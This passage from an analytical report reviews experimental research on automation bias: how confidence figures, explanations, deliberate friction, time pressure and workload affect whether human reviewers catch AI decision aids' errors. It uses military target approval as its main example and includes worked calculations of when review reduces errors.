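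The situation was nearly the reverse with Skitka's aid. About 94% of its instructions were right, so students who followed it did well most of the time. Reviewers who found that most of an aid's flags were false might instead learn to dismiss them, and miss some of the 19 real threats. Skitka's students followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions, but no one should expect the same rate with a different aid and different traffic.

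### From students to professionals

Experiments with students can show that an aid causes errors, because experimenters can randomly assign enough of them to work with or without it. The large difference on unannounced events leaves little doubt that the aid caused errors here. But these students had practised for only about ten minutes, were earning course credit and could not hurt anybody by making a mistake. Trained crews know more about the task and have more reason to care. Unlike the students, they may also have used an aid for years without seeing it fail.

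Experiments with professionals suggest that training does not remove the problem. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it. Their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect, and was marginally worse with automation prone to misses than with automation prone to false alarms.

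In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists still fell from about 82% to 45%.

Some newer evidence concerns language models, which give advice in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and diagnostic advice from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour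 course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

The scores average all six cases, so the loss on the three faulty ones was probably about twice the overall difference. The trial confirms that people can follow wrong advice from a language model, even after training. It doesn't show whether fluent prose is more misleading than a bare label, because every doctor received prose. It also doesn't show how often such advice is wrong in practice, because the researchers chose the number of errors. Newer models may make fewer errors, which would help patients overall but could leave doctors less prepared for the remaining ones.

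Pilots are probably the closest of these groups to a warship's crew. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation failed. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful to begin with, so the finding does not show that an armed force could make its reviewers more careful by declaring them responsible.

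Some of the pilots also remembered seeing expected cues that had not been there, much as the Vincennes crew remembered a descent. A reviewer who says afterwards that the imagery confirmed the software's recommendation may be sincere but wrong, so an investigator would need a record of what was on the screen.

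## Experiments on showing evidence, confidence and explanations

The students in Skitka's flight simulation could have caught every wrong instruction by looking at the gauges and the map. Experiments give mixed support to the obvious remedy of showing people the basis for a machine's recommendation alongside it. This works best when the display helps people spot mistakes quickly. Displays that only give reasons for a recommendation often make people more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong.

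### Four things a screen can show

Suppose an aid labels a vehicle in an aerial image as a missile launcher. Besides the label, the screen could show any of the following.

| On the screen | Example | Use to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | The image, with its time and place | Judging the vehicle independently |
| Evidence for and against | For: it is as long as a launcher. Against: it is parked in a builder's yard | Finding a fact that does not fit the label |
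| Confidence figure | 72% | Deciding how carefully to check |
| Explanation of the model's reasoning | The part of the image that raised the score most | Judging whether the model relied on something sensible |

People can easily confuse evidence about the vehicle with an explanation of how the model scored it, because both look like reasons for the score. The vehicle's length may be good evidence that it is a launcher, even if the model gave it a high score because of a shadow. The Navy's Basis for Assessment panel listed facts about a track, which officers could check without knowing how the software worked.

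Showing users the situation and letting them decide what to do seems to limit the damage when an aid is wrong. Sarter and colleagues tested an aid that helped people handle ice on an aircraft, comparing status displays, which described the icing, with command displays, which recommended a response. Accurate information on either display improved people's handling, but inaccurate information made them do worse than they did with no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and unfamiliar icing conditions. However, a status display still contains the aid's interpretation, so this is only indirect evidence for showing people the source data.

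### When review beats following the aid

Whether a display helps depends on how it changes two rates. Let *a* be the share of an aid's recommendations that are right. A reviewer rejects a share *r* of the right recommendations and a share *w* of the wrong ones. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right answer, and rejecting a right one produces an error. Out of all decisions, the reviewer therefore corrects (1 − *a*)*w* and spoils *ar*. Review reduces errors only if

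(1 − *a*)*w* > *ar*, or equivalently *w*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

| Accuracy of the aid | Minimum ratio of *w* to *r* | Highest *r* at which review can help, even if the reviewer catches every error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 67% |
| 75% | 3 | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 99% | 99 | 1% |

If an aid is right 90% of the time, reviewers make fewer errors than the aid alone only if they reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate of right advice. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 recommendations and reject 40 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. They reject wrong advice at eight times the rate of right advice, so they can tell the difference to some extent. But they let 60 errors through and add 45, for a total of 105, while following the aid every time would have produced 100.

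This calculation must use the accuracy of the recommendations under review. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts, the aid classified 95% of contacts correctly, but only 28% of its flags were right. Someone reviewing the flags therefore had far more scope to help than if 95% of them had been right. The condition is also harder to meet when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

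One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. If following a wrong recommendation does *K* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, review is better than always following the aid when *K*(1 − *a*)*w* > *ar*. With 90% accuracy, *w*/*r* must exceed 9/*K*. If *K* is 3, the reviewer only needs to reject wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice.

If *K* is 10, the minimum ratio is 0.9, so even rejecting recommendations at random would reduce the loss. Rejecting everything would produce a loss of 900 units per 1,000 recommendations, compared with 1,000 for following everything. A useful reviewer has to do better than both policies. The reviewers in the example do, because their 60 bad approvals and 45 bad rejections produce a loss of 645 units.

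In a ship's self-defence, by contrast, ignoring a correct missile warning may do more harm than acting on a false one. If it does ten times as much harm, the minimum ratio rises to 90. The same reviewers would then reduce the harm from planned strikes but increase the danger to the ship.

A new display has to pass a similar test. If both kinds of error do equal harm and the aid is 90% accurate, each percentage point the display adds to *r* cancels nine points added to *w*. A display that makes reviewers more suspicious of everything will usually fail this test.

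### How often people improve on an aid

Most experiments suggest that people with an aid do better than people without one, but not better than the aid alone when the aid is more accurate than the person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a person does when approving a target.

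On average, people with AI help scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone.

The condition for useful review helps to explain this pattern, because reviewers of an accurate aid have few mistakes to correct and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the pattern also arises because people who are good at a task are good at telling when to trust the aid.

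One experiment used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, and people with the AI judged 69% correctly, so they would have done better by always following it. For the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes.

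This is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard. An armed force has most reason to buy an aid when it outperforms the force's analysts, which is also when those analysts are least likely to improve on it. However, the hotel and bird tasks gave the person and the AI the same text or photograph. A reviewer who has information the aid lacks, such as a report from a patrol near the target, may be able to correct even a very accurate aid.

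Law or policy may also forbid letting the aid decide alone. The more relevant comparison is then with unaided people, and people usually did better with the AI than without it.

Across the experiments, showing an explanation or a confidence figure made no significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on both. But the results varied greatly between experiments, and an average effect near zero could combine some displays that help with others that do harm. Individual experiments give a better idea of which displays help and which do harm.

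### Confidence figures

Knowing an aid's overall accuracy does not help a reviewer decide which recommendations to doubt. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether continually updated confidence information would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its current confidence and how that had changed.

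The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the best evidence for a confidence display, because it comes from professionals and measures what happened to the aircraft. But each group had only 15 pilots. The pilots could also see the aircraft react and try something else. Someone who approves a missile strike cannot try again, so the same display might help them less.

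A confidence score can help a reviewer decide which of a model's outputs to check. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a model labelled 50 book reviews as positive or negative and got 42 right. It was right about 24 of the 25 labels in which it had most confidence but only 18 of the other 25, so seven of its eight mistakes were in the less confident half. If rejecting a right label is as bad as accepting a wrong one, a reviewer of that half would need to reject wrong labels at only about 2.6 times the rate of right ones for the rejections to do as much good as harm. In the confident half the rate would need to be 24 times as high, so it would usually be better to accept the label.

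This works only if the model makes more mistakes when its confidence is low. The model's original scores were poorly calibrated, a common fault of neural networks, and the researchers had to correct them using other reviews with known answers. An armed force would need a similar set of targets with confirmed identities, and the correction might stop working when the enemy changed its vehicles or camouflage. A misleading confidence score could be worse than none, because reviewers would be less likely to check the mistakes the model made most confidently.

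People may also ignore a figure that is correct. In an experiment in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants could let a drone look for potholes automatically or do it themselves. When the simulated weather turned bad, a reliability indicator showed a large drop in the drone's performance. Participants who had only the indicator kept relying on the drone, although they would have been more accurate doing the task themselves.

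Other participants also received prompts to reconsider how much they trusted the drone. They became better at telling potholes from undamaged road in bad weather, though the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Skitka's "Verify" prompt appeared with every instruction and made no difference. A prompt that appears only when people seem to trust the machine too much gives them a reason to look again.

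Some studies of calibration do not measure performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* relies on users' own judgement that their trust matches the system's abilities. Someone who trusts a system too much will probably think their trust is about right, so such answers cannot show whether a display helps people reject wrong advice. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, a proposal for future fighter cockpits, more usefully recommends measuring when pilots intervene and how they recover from the system's errors. It treats the benefit of explanations that include uncertainty as a hypothesis to test.

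### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations would add anything to a recommendation shown with a confidence figure. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The model was about as accurate as people working alone, leaving room for each to correct the other. In the review tasks, participants earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right. The model was right 84% of the time, so they could not earn the bonus by always following it.

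On the reviews, some participants saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model. A program called LIME estimated each word's influence, roughly by removing words and measuring how the model's output changed. Others saw phrases that one of the researchers chose as good evidence. On the logic questions, the explanation was a short argument for the recommended answer.

For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence figure, better than either people or the model alone. They reached 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended label. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either.

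The small differences in the totals hid larger effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations led people to accept the model's answers more often but did not make them better at judging those answers, so both *r* and *w* fell in the condition for useful review.

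On the book reviews, by contrast, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could recognise the model's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught people to rely on the model less. If so, explanations are most dangerous when the model's mistakes are hard to see, which is also when people most need help.

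Participants learned after every answer on the review tasks whether they had been right, which should have helped them discover when the model was unreliable. Reviewers of military targets seldom get such feedback, so they might do worse with persuasive explanations than these participants did.

The experiment also tested arguments for the alternative answer, which makes it relevant to the naval evidence panel. One version always explained the model's two most likely answers, while another did so only when the model's confidence was low. The second version made people less likely to agree with doubtful recommendations, as intended, but did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

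One likely reason is that people came to distrust the model without knowing the right answer. An evidence panel could leave a reviewer in the same position.

### Explanations that make mistakes easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. Many explanations save no effort. If an aid estimates the calories in a meal by listing an estimate for each ingredient, checking the list is about as hard as estimating the whole meal, so people have little reason to use the explanation and may accept the answer unchecked.

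To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Solving such a maze takes a long time, but tracing a path through it is fairly quick.

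Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the path but did not help, apparently because following them was too much work. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate could well be above zero, but the result fits the theory.

People also accepted fewer wrong exits from the AI when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth about ten cents on average at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Reviewers of targets have much stronger moral reasons to be careful, but a headquarters that rewards them for the number of targets they process discourages checking, because each check takes time they could spend on another target.

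The mazes were an unusually favourable case because people could check the AI's path against the walls. If the path stayed inside them, the exit was right, and if it crossed one, the AI had made a mistake. No display can prove in this way that a man is a fighter. The experimenters also made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault, which a real model's explanations may lack.

Even so, parts of a military identification can be easy to check. On Vincennes, the identification supervisor's device was still set to the airfield when he read out the military code. A mark on the map showing where the device was listening might have made the mistake obvious, although it would not have explained how anyone reached the conclusion "F-14". Designers could look for details that are similarly easy to check in an AI decision aid, such as the age of an image or the point at which the software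 joined two reports into one object.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any recommendation. It generates this like its other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. Nothing in that process ensures that the justification describes the computation behind the recommendation.

Testers can check whether an aid's recommendation depends on the evidence it cites by removing that evidence and running the aid again. Suppose an aid recommends a building as a command post and cites the antennas on its roof. If the recommendation stays the same after the testers remove the antennas from the image, the antennas were probably not essential to it. One such test is not conclusive, since several pieces of evidence may each have been sufficient, but a pattern across many cases would be informative.

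An explanation can be very useful when it reveals a bad reason, because a reviewer who correctly learns that the software relied on a shadow has grounds to reject its recommendation. An explanation is dangerous when it gives a good reason in place of the bad one the software actually used. If the explanation cites antennas, the reviewer may check that they are there and approve a building that the software picked for something irrelevant.

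Good prose could make this worse. For the logic questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, one of the researchers wrote plausible arguments for wrong answers, matching the tone and length of a textbook's explanations of the right ones. Those arguments made people more likely to accept the wrong answers. People wrote the arguments, so the result is about persuasive writing in general, but there is no obvious reason why a machine's argument would be easier to resist.

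### Making people think before they accept

Better information helps little if reviewers do not think about it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether committing to an answer before seeing the machine's helps people. Their online experiment with 199 people also included two other designs that made advice slightly harder to accept.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

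| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The obstacles more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed because, judging from the averages, accuracy on the questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%, which offset most of the gain. Always following the AI would have given the right ingredient 75% of the time, so neither kind of display produced useful review in this task.

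The case for the obstacles would be much stronger if accepting wrong advice did more harm than rejecting correct advice, as it may when the advice is to bomb a building. The case would be weaker for defence against a missile.

The results for the three obstacles did not differ significantly, and the figures above combine them. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down in general, but it does not show that having them commit to an answer first is the best way to do it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study, though, in which people made better decisions when they saw a recommendation after making their own decision.

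Obstacles also make a system less acceptable to its users. People rated these designs as significantly more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for immediate advice. Those who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An armed force that chose a display based on officers' preferences might therefore pick the one that protects them least against the AI's errors.

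Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, defend deliberate friction on moral grounds. They argue that the purpose of having a person in the loop is for that person to exercise judgement and answer for the decision. Someone who follows a machine despite contrary evidence, because it has usually been right, does not fulfil that purpose. This is a reason for friction even where it does not improve accuracy, although people harmed by a mistaken strike would presumably care more about accuracy.

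One proposed tool, a "reflection machine", asks the user questions, such as whether the data have another explanation or what the aid may have overlooked. Another, a "defeater", is a warning that an output may be unreliable, which requires the user to consult other indicators. The naval eye-tracking study gives slight support for asking users such questions.

People could come to rely on the questioning software as well. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it poses questions instead of supplying answers, so there is less for anyone to defer to. This is only partly convincing, because a reviewer who gets no question about a target may assume that there is nothing to worry about, which would be a new error of omission.

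Organisations can also discourage analysts from rejecting recommendations by requiring a long justification for each rejection but only one click for an approval. Requiring a reason for either decision would remove that imbalance. A commander who thought wrongful strikes much worse than missed targets could require more work for approval than for rejection.

How much a delay matters depends on the setting. A 30-second delay on each of 300 targets would take two and a half hours of reviewers' time, which a headquarters working on a 72-hour cycle could accommodate. The captain of Vincennes had less than a minute to decide, and the same delay would have taken more than half of it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their tools need some time for reflection and will not suit decisions that people must make within seconds.

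## Experiments on review under time pressure

Making reviewers slow down works only if they have time to spare. "Time pressure" can mean a short deadline for one decision, more decisions than the staff can handle, or fear of what will happen if the decision comes too late. These problems need different remedies. For example, extra reviewers can shorten a queue of targets, but they don't give a ship's captain more time to decide what to do about an approaching aircraft.

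Laboratory studies mostly reproduce deadlines. A few also reproduce heavy workloads by asking people to get through as many cases as they can, but hardly any reproduce fear. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, a 2023 paper, argues that high stress can shift people from deliberate to intuitive decisions about when to rely on a machine. Experiments that use only a countdown on a screen can test this claim only weakly.

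### Reliance on an aid when the clock is running

The best-known result in this field is that a deadline can improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller. People who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, people complied with the aid more and performed as well as it did or better.

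One would expect this if people overrule a good aid too often. In a follow-up with 72 students, *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, the aid was right 95% of the time. Overruling an aid that accurate reduces errors only if people reject wrong advice at more than 19 times the rate at which they reject right advice. Few people are that selective, so a deadline that discourages them from overruling the aid reduces errors.

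Depending more on an aid under time pressure does harm if the aid is poor. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an aid of high or low reliability. Time pressure made people depend on the aid more, which improved results with the reliable aid and worsened them with the unreliable one. Tunstall and Rice also found that the benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find, presumably because people could find them in time without help.

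Two recent studies also found that people relied more on automation under time pressure. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

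The system's verdicts improved people's accuracy most under the tighter time limits. Even with this help, people were on average less accurate than the system alone. They also had trouble correcting its mistakes. Each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each time limit, so a modest change in how many people accepted would be hard to detect. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the results were not statistically significant, probably because people did so well unaided.

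In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, and the experts relied on it significantly more under the time limit.

In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. With 28 experts and 20 images, 7% is only about 39 reversals, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change in how often they happened. The 7% is also a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have given way to wrong advice at a higher rate.

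Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people search X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, with no aid, a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. The shorter limit never improved performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite this as a study in which people relied on the aid less under time pressure.

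*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports a related experiment that recorded how much of each image people looked at before they decided. The 45 novices had either five or ten seconds to uncover each image piece by piece with the mouse. With the shorter limit, they detected fewer weapons and uncovered less of the bags that contained none. An aid that was right 85% of the time made their performance worse overall. It is a mistake to follow an aid because time is short if people would do better without it in the same time.

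*Offloading Score*, a 2026 paper that proposes a new measure of reliance on AI, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust". That seems too strong given the luggage experiments. The paper also assumes this claim when testing its measure. In its experiment, 20 people had one hour for a programming task and another 20 had four, on the assumption that a valid measure should give the one-hour group a higher score. A higher score would then support the measure, but it could not independently confirm that time pressure increases reliance.

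### Military tasks with a time limit

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2009) studied people matching missiles to missions with the help of planning software. They report that participants used the automation significantly more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. More frequent use does not by itself show that participants accepted the software's answers uncritically.

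*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some blocks of trials, they saw an AI recommendation after reading about the situation. They attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified, in 2% where it was clearly wrong, and in 60% of moral dilemmas, where an attack would kill enemies but might harm civilians or infrastructure.

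The researchers expected time pressure to increase over-reliance and so change people's decisions, but the type of case is the only factor they report as significantly affecting the rate of attacks. The deadline may still have caused errors, because the overall rate could stay the same if some people attacked when they should not have and others held back when they should have attacked. The researchers also do not report how often people followed wrong recommendations.

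Participants felt less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with the AI and 75 without it. It was 71 when they had four seconds to decide and 73 when they had 15. Salatino and colleagues take the deadline's effect as support for the idea that pressure may lead to over-reliance. But someone with four seconds to decide might reasonably feel less responsible even if they ignored the AI.

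*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft) describes an experiment that measured errors more directly. People accepted or rejected software's advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and they detected fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. The task is closer to what a reviewer of targets does, and the result is evidence against treating a rushed approval as equivalent to an unhurried one.

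### Who answers first, the person or the machine

Some of the disagreement between experiments may come from the order of events. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens using a set of logical rules. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and a second-best one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70.

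In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, two of them with timers on the screen. The timers did not significantly increase over-reliance among people who saw the advice first. But after working with timers, people kept working in much the same way without them, so the blocks without timers were no longer a reliable comparison. If reviewers behave similarly, those who learn the job under time pressure may keep making hurried checks when they have time for better ones.

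In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked a whole 20-minute session either with timers or without them. The timer for each case recommended a 60-second limit but did not enforce it. The table omits a group that received a mixture of the arrangements.

| | Without timers | With timers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Score 0.66; 86 seconds per case | Score 0.51; 44 seconds |
| Advice before the person answers | Score 0.77; 76 seconds; followed 41% of poor advice | Score 0.74; 41 seconds; followed 59% |
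| Advice after a first answer | Score 0.79; 79 seconds; followed 36% of poor advice | Score 0.76; 55 seconds; followed 44% |

When the advice came first, time pressure significantly increased the share of poor advice that people followed. Their average score fell only slightly, though, and stayed a little above the AI's score of 0.70, which they would have got by following it every time. People without the AI did much worse, so following it more often was probably better than working alone at that speed.

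"Poor advice" here includes second-best medicines, which were correct but not ideal. Accepting one to save time can be sensible. Giving an alien a second-best medicine is a much smaller error than striking the wrong building, so the rise from 41% to 59% does not translate directly into a rise in serious mistakes.

Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice relied on poor advice significantly less, but took 14 seconds longer per case. At those speeds, a person would get through about 29 cases in 20 minutes when seeing the advice first, and about 22 when answering first. Seeing the advice first would earn them about 22 points and lose them eight, while answering first would earn about 17 and lose five. Which order is better depends on what happens to the seven extra cases. Speed matters a great deal if they are patients who would otherwise go untreated, but it may not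 if they are optional targets.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to give a first answer and how long they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task.

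A plausible explanation is that people who run out of time keep the answer they already have, which is the machine's advice if that came first and their own judgment otherwise. Rieger and Manzey's results fit this fairly well. When the advice came before people inspected the luggage, the shorter time limit reduced performance with or without an aid, but when it came afterwards, only people working without an aid did worse.

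Having reviewers record a view before they see the software's label therefore seems to work under moderate time pressure, at least on puzzles and luggage. But it also makes reviewers' mistakes harder to correct. When the software is right and the reviewer is wrong, a reviewer with little time to reconsider is less likely to switch to the right answer.

### Sixty recommendations an hour

The effects of volume are easier to calculate. Suppose software sends a headquarters 60 recommended targets an hour, and a proper check of each takes four minutes. Two reviewers working without a break can complete 30 checks an hour. The other 30 recommendations must wait, be dropped or be approved after a shorter check.

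The headquarters receives 600 recommendations over ten hours. Suppose 480 are sound and 120 are wrong. Reviewers who spend four minutes on each recommendation they check reject 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the sound ones. If they spend two minutes, they reject 50% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. They can either check 300 recommendations, chosen at random, for four minutes each or check all 600 for two minutes each.

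| Policy | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets refused or dropped | Left in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 300; the rest wait | 6 | 12 | 300 |
| Check 300; refuse the rest by default | 6 | 252 | 0 |
| Check 300; approve the rest by default | 66 | 12 | 0 |
| Give all 600 a two-minute look | 60 | 48 | 0 |

Changing the default from refusal to approval lets through 60 more wrong targets and 240 more sound ones, although the reviewers do the same work. Giving every target a two-minute look lets through nearly as many wrong targets as approving half of all targets unchecked, and it refuses four times as many sound ones. A commander could still truthfully report that a person had looked at every target. These results depend on the assumed rates, which an armed force would have to measure for its own reviewers.

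Letting the recommendations wait is less safe than it looks, because the queue grows by 30 an hour. After ten hours, the reviewers would need another ten to clear it, even if nothing new arrived. By then many of the vehicles would have moved, and an old recommendation could lead to a strike on whatever had taken their place.

With a human in the loop, an AI recommendation is formally refused unless a reviewer approves it. But if headquarters expects reviewers to clear the queue every hour, they can do so by approving whatever they have no time to check, which has the same result as approval by default.

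Inaction is not always safe either. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, failing to answer in time counted as finding no weapon. At a real airport, that default would let the bag onto the aircraft.

The simplest remedy is to hire two more reviewers or halve the number of recommendations. But if a software update doubles the output to 120 recommendations an hour without making them more accurate, the headquarters needs eight reviewers to check them all properly.

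### The argument that approval fails when time is short

These findings are relevant to a common argument against relying on human approval as a safeguard. It has five premises.

1. Approval prevents mistakes only if reviewers reject wrong recommendations much more readily than right ones.
2. To do that, they must check something other than the recommendation itself.
3. A useful check takes some minimum amount of time.
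4. In combat or a busy headquarters, reviewers often have less time than that.
5. Reviewers who cannot check a recommendation mostly approve it.

The conclusion is that wrong recommendations go through almost as if nobody had reviewed them.

If rejecting a sound recommendation does as much harm as approving a wrong one, review helps only when reviewers reject more wrong recommendations than sound ones. Reviewers usually have to check a recommendation to tell whether it is wrong, but an experienced analyst might notice within seconds that the software has labelled a familiar water tower as a missile launcher. Quick recognition can catch mistakes that are obvious to an expert, but it is unlikely to help with an ambiguous case like Flight 655.

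Good evidence indicates that checking takes time. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* describes an experiment in which people answered clinical questions, then tried again with a medical literature search system. The share of correct answers rose by 10.3 percentage points under high time pressure and by 28.6 points under low time pressure. The system supplied articles, not AI recommendations, so the result concerns the value of looking things up, which a reviewer also has to do.

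Press reports of very short approval times in Gaza suggest that some reviewers have too little time, while a headquarters that plans days ahead could usually give its reviewers more.

The weakest premise is that hurried reviewers mostly approve the aid's recommendations. Some of the experiments found that people relied more on the aid under time pressure, but others did not, and people who formed their own view first sometimes stuck to it. A reviewer who habitually refuses when unsure would approve few wrong targets but would also reject many sound ones. The premise is more convincing if a headquarters expects approvals, because reviewers then have a reason to approve that the students in these experiments lacked.

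The argument therefore holds against some uses of human approval, but not all. It also does not show that rushed reviewers should overrule the software more often. A deadline usually reduces people's accuracy but not the software's, so a reviewer with ten seconds may do best to follow a well-tested aid. But then the safeguard is the testing, and the reviewer's approval adds little to it.

### What an armed force could do instead

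Commanders can make part of the judgement in advance. They might rule out strikes near hospitals, or require two independent sources before anyone approves a strike on a house. A reviewer under time pressure then only has to check whether those conditions hold. The captain who faced the Iranian F-4s did something similar when he chose a minimum distance at which he would prepare to fire. But such rules depend on accurate data. A limit on strikes near hospitals does not protect a clinic that is missing from the map. The people who write the rules also cannot foresee every situation.

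The time an aid saves could go into checking. If software cuts the work of preparing a target from 30 minutes to five, a reviewer could look for mistakes for ten minutes and the whole process would still take half as long. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people without timers used the aid mostly to do better work. They scored 0.77 with the advice first and 0.66 with no AI, and took only about ten seconds less per case. But a force that buys software to strike more targets may not want to spend the saved time on checks.

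Reviewers could also concentrate on the doubtful cases. Suppose the two reviewers in the example check the 300 recommendations that the software rates least certain, and these include 100 of the 120 wrong ones. At the same rates as before, they would let through ten wrong targets among these 300. If the rest were approved by default, another 20 would get through unchecked. The total would be 30 instead of 66, with no extra staff or time.

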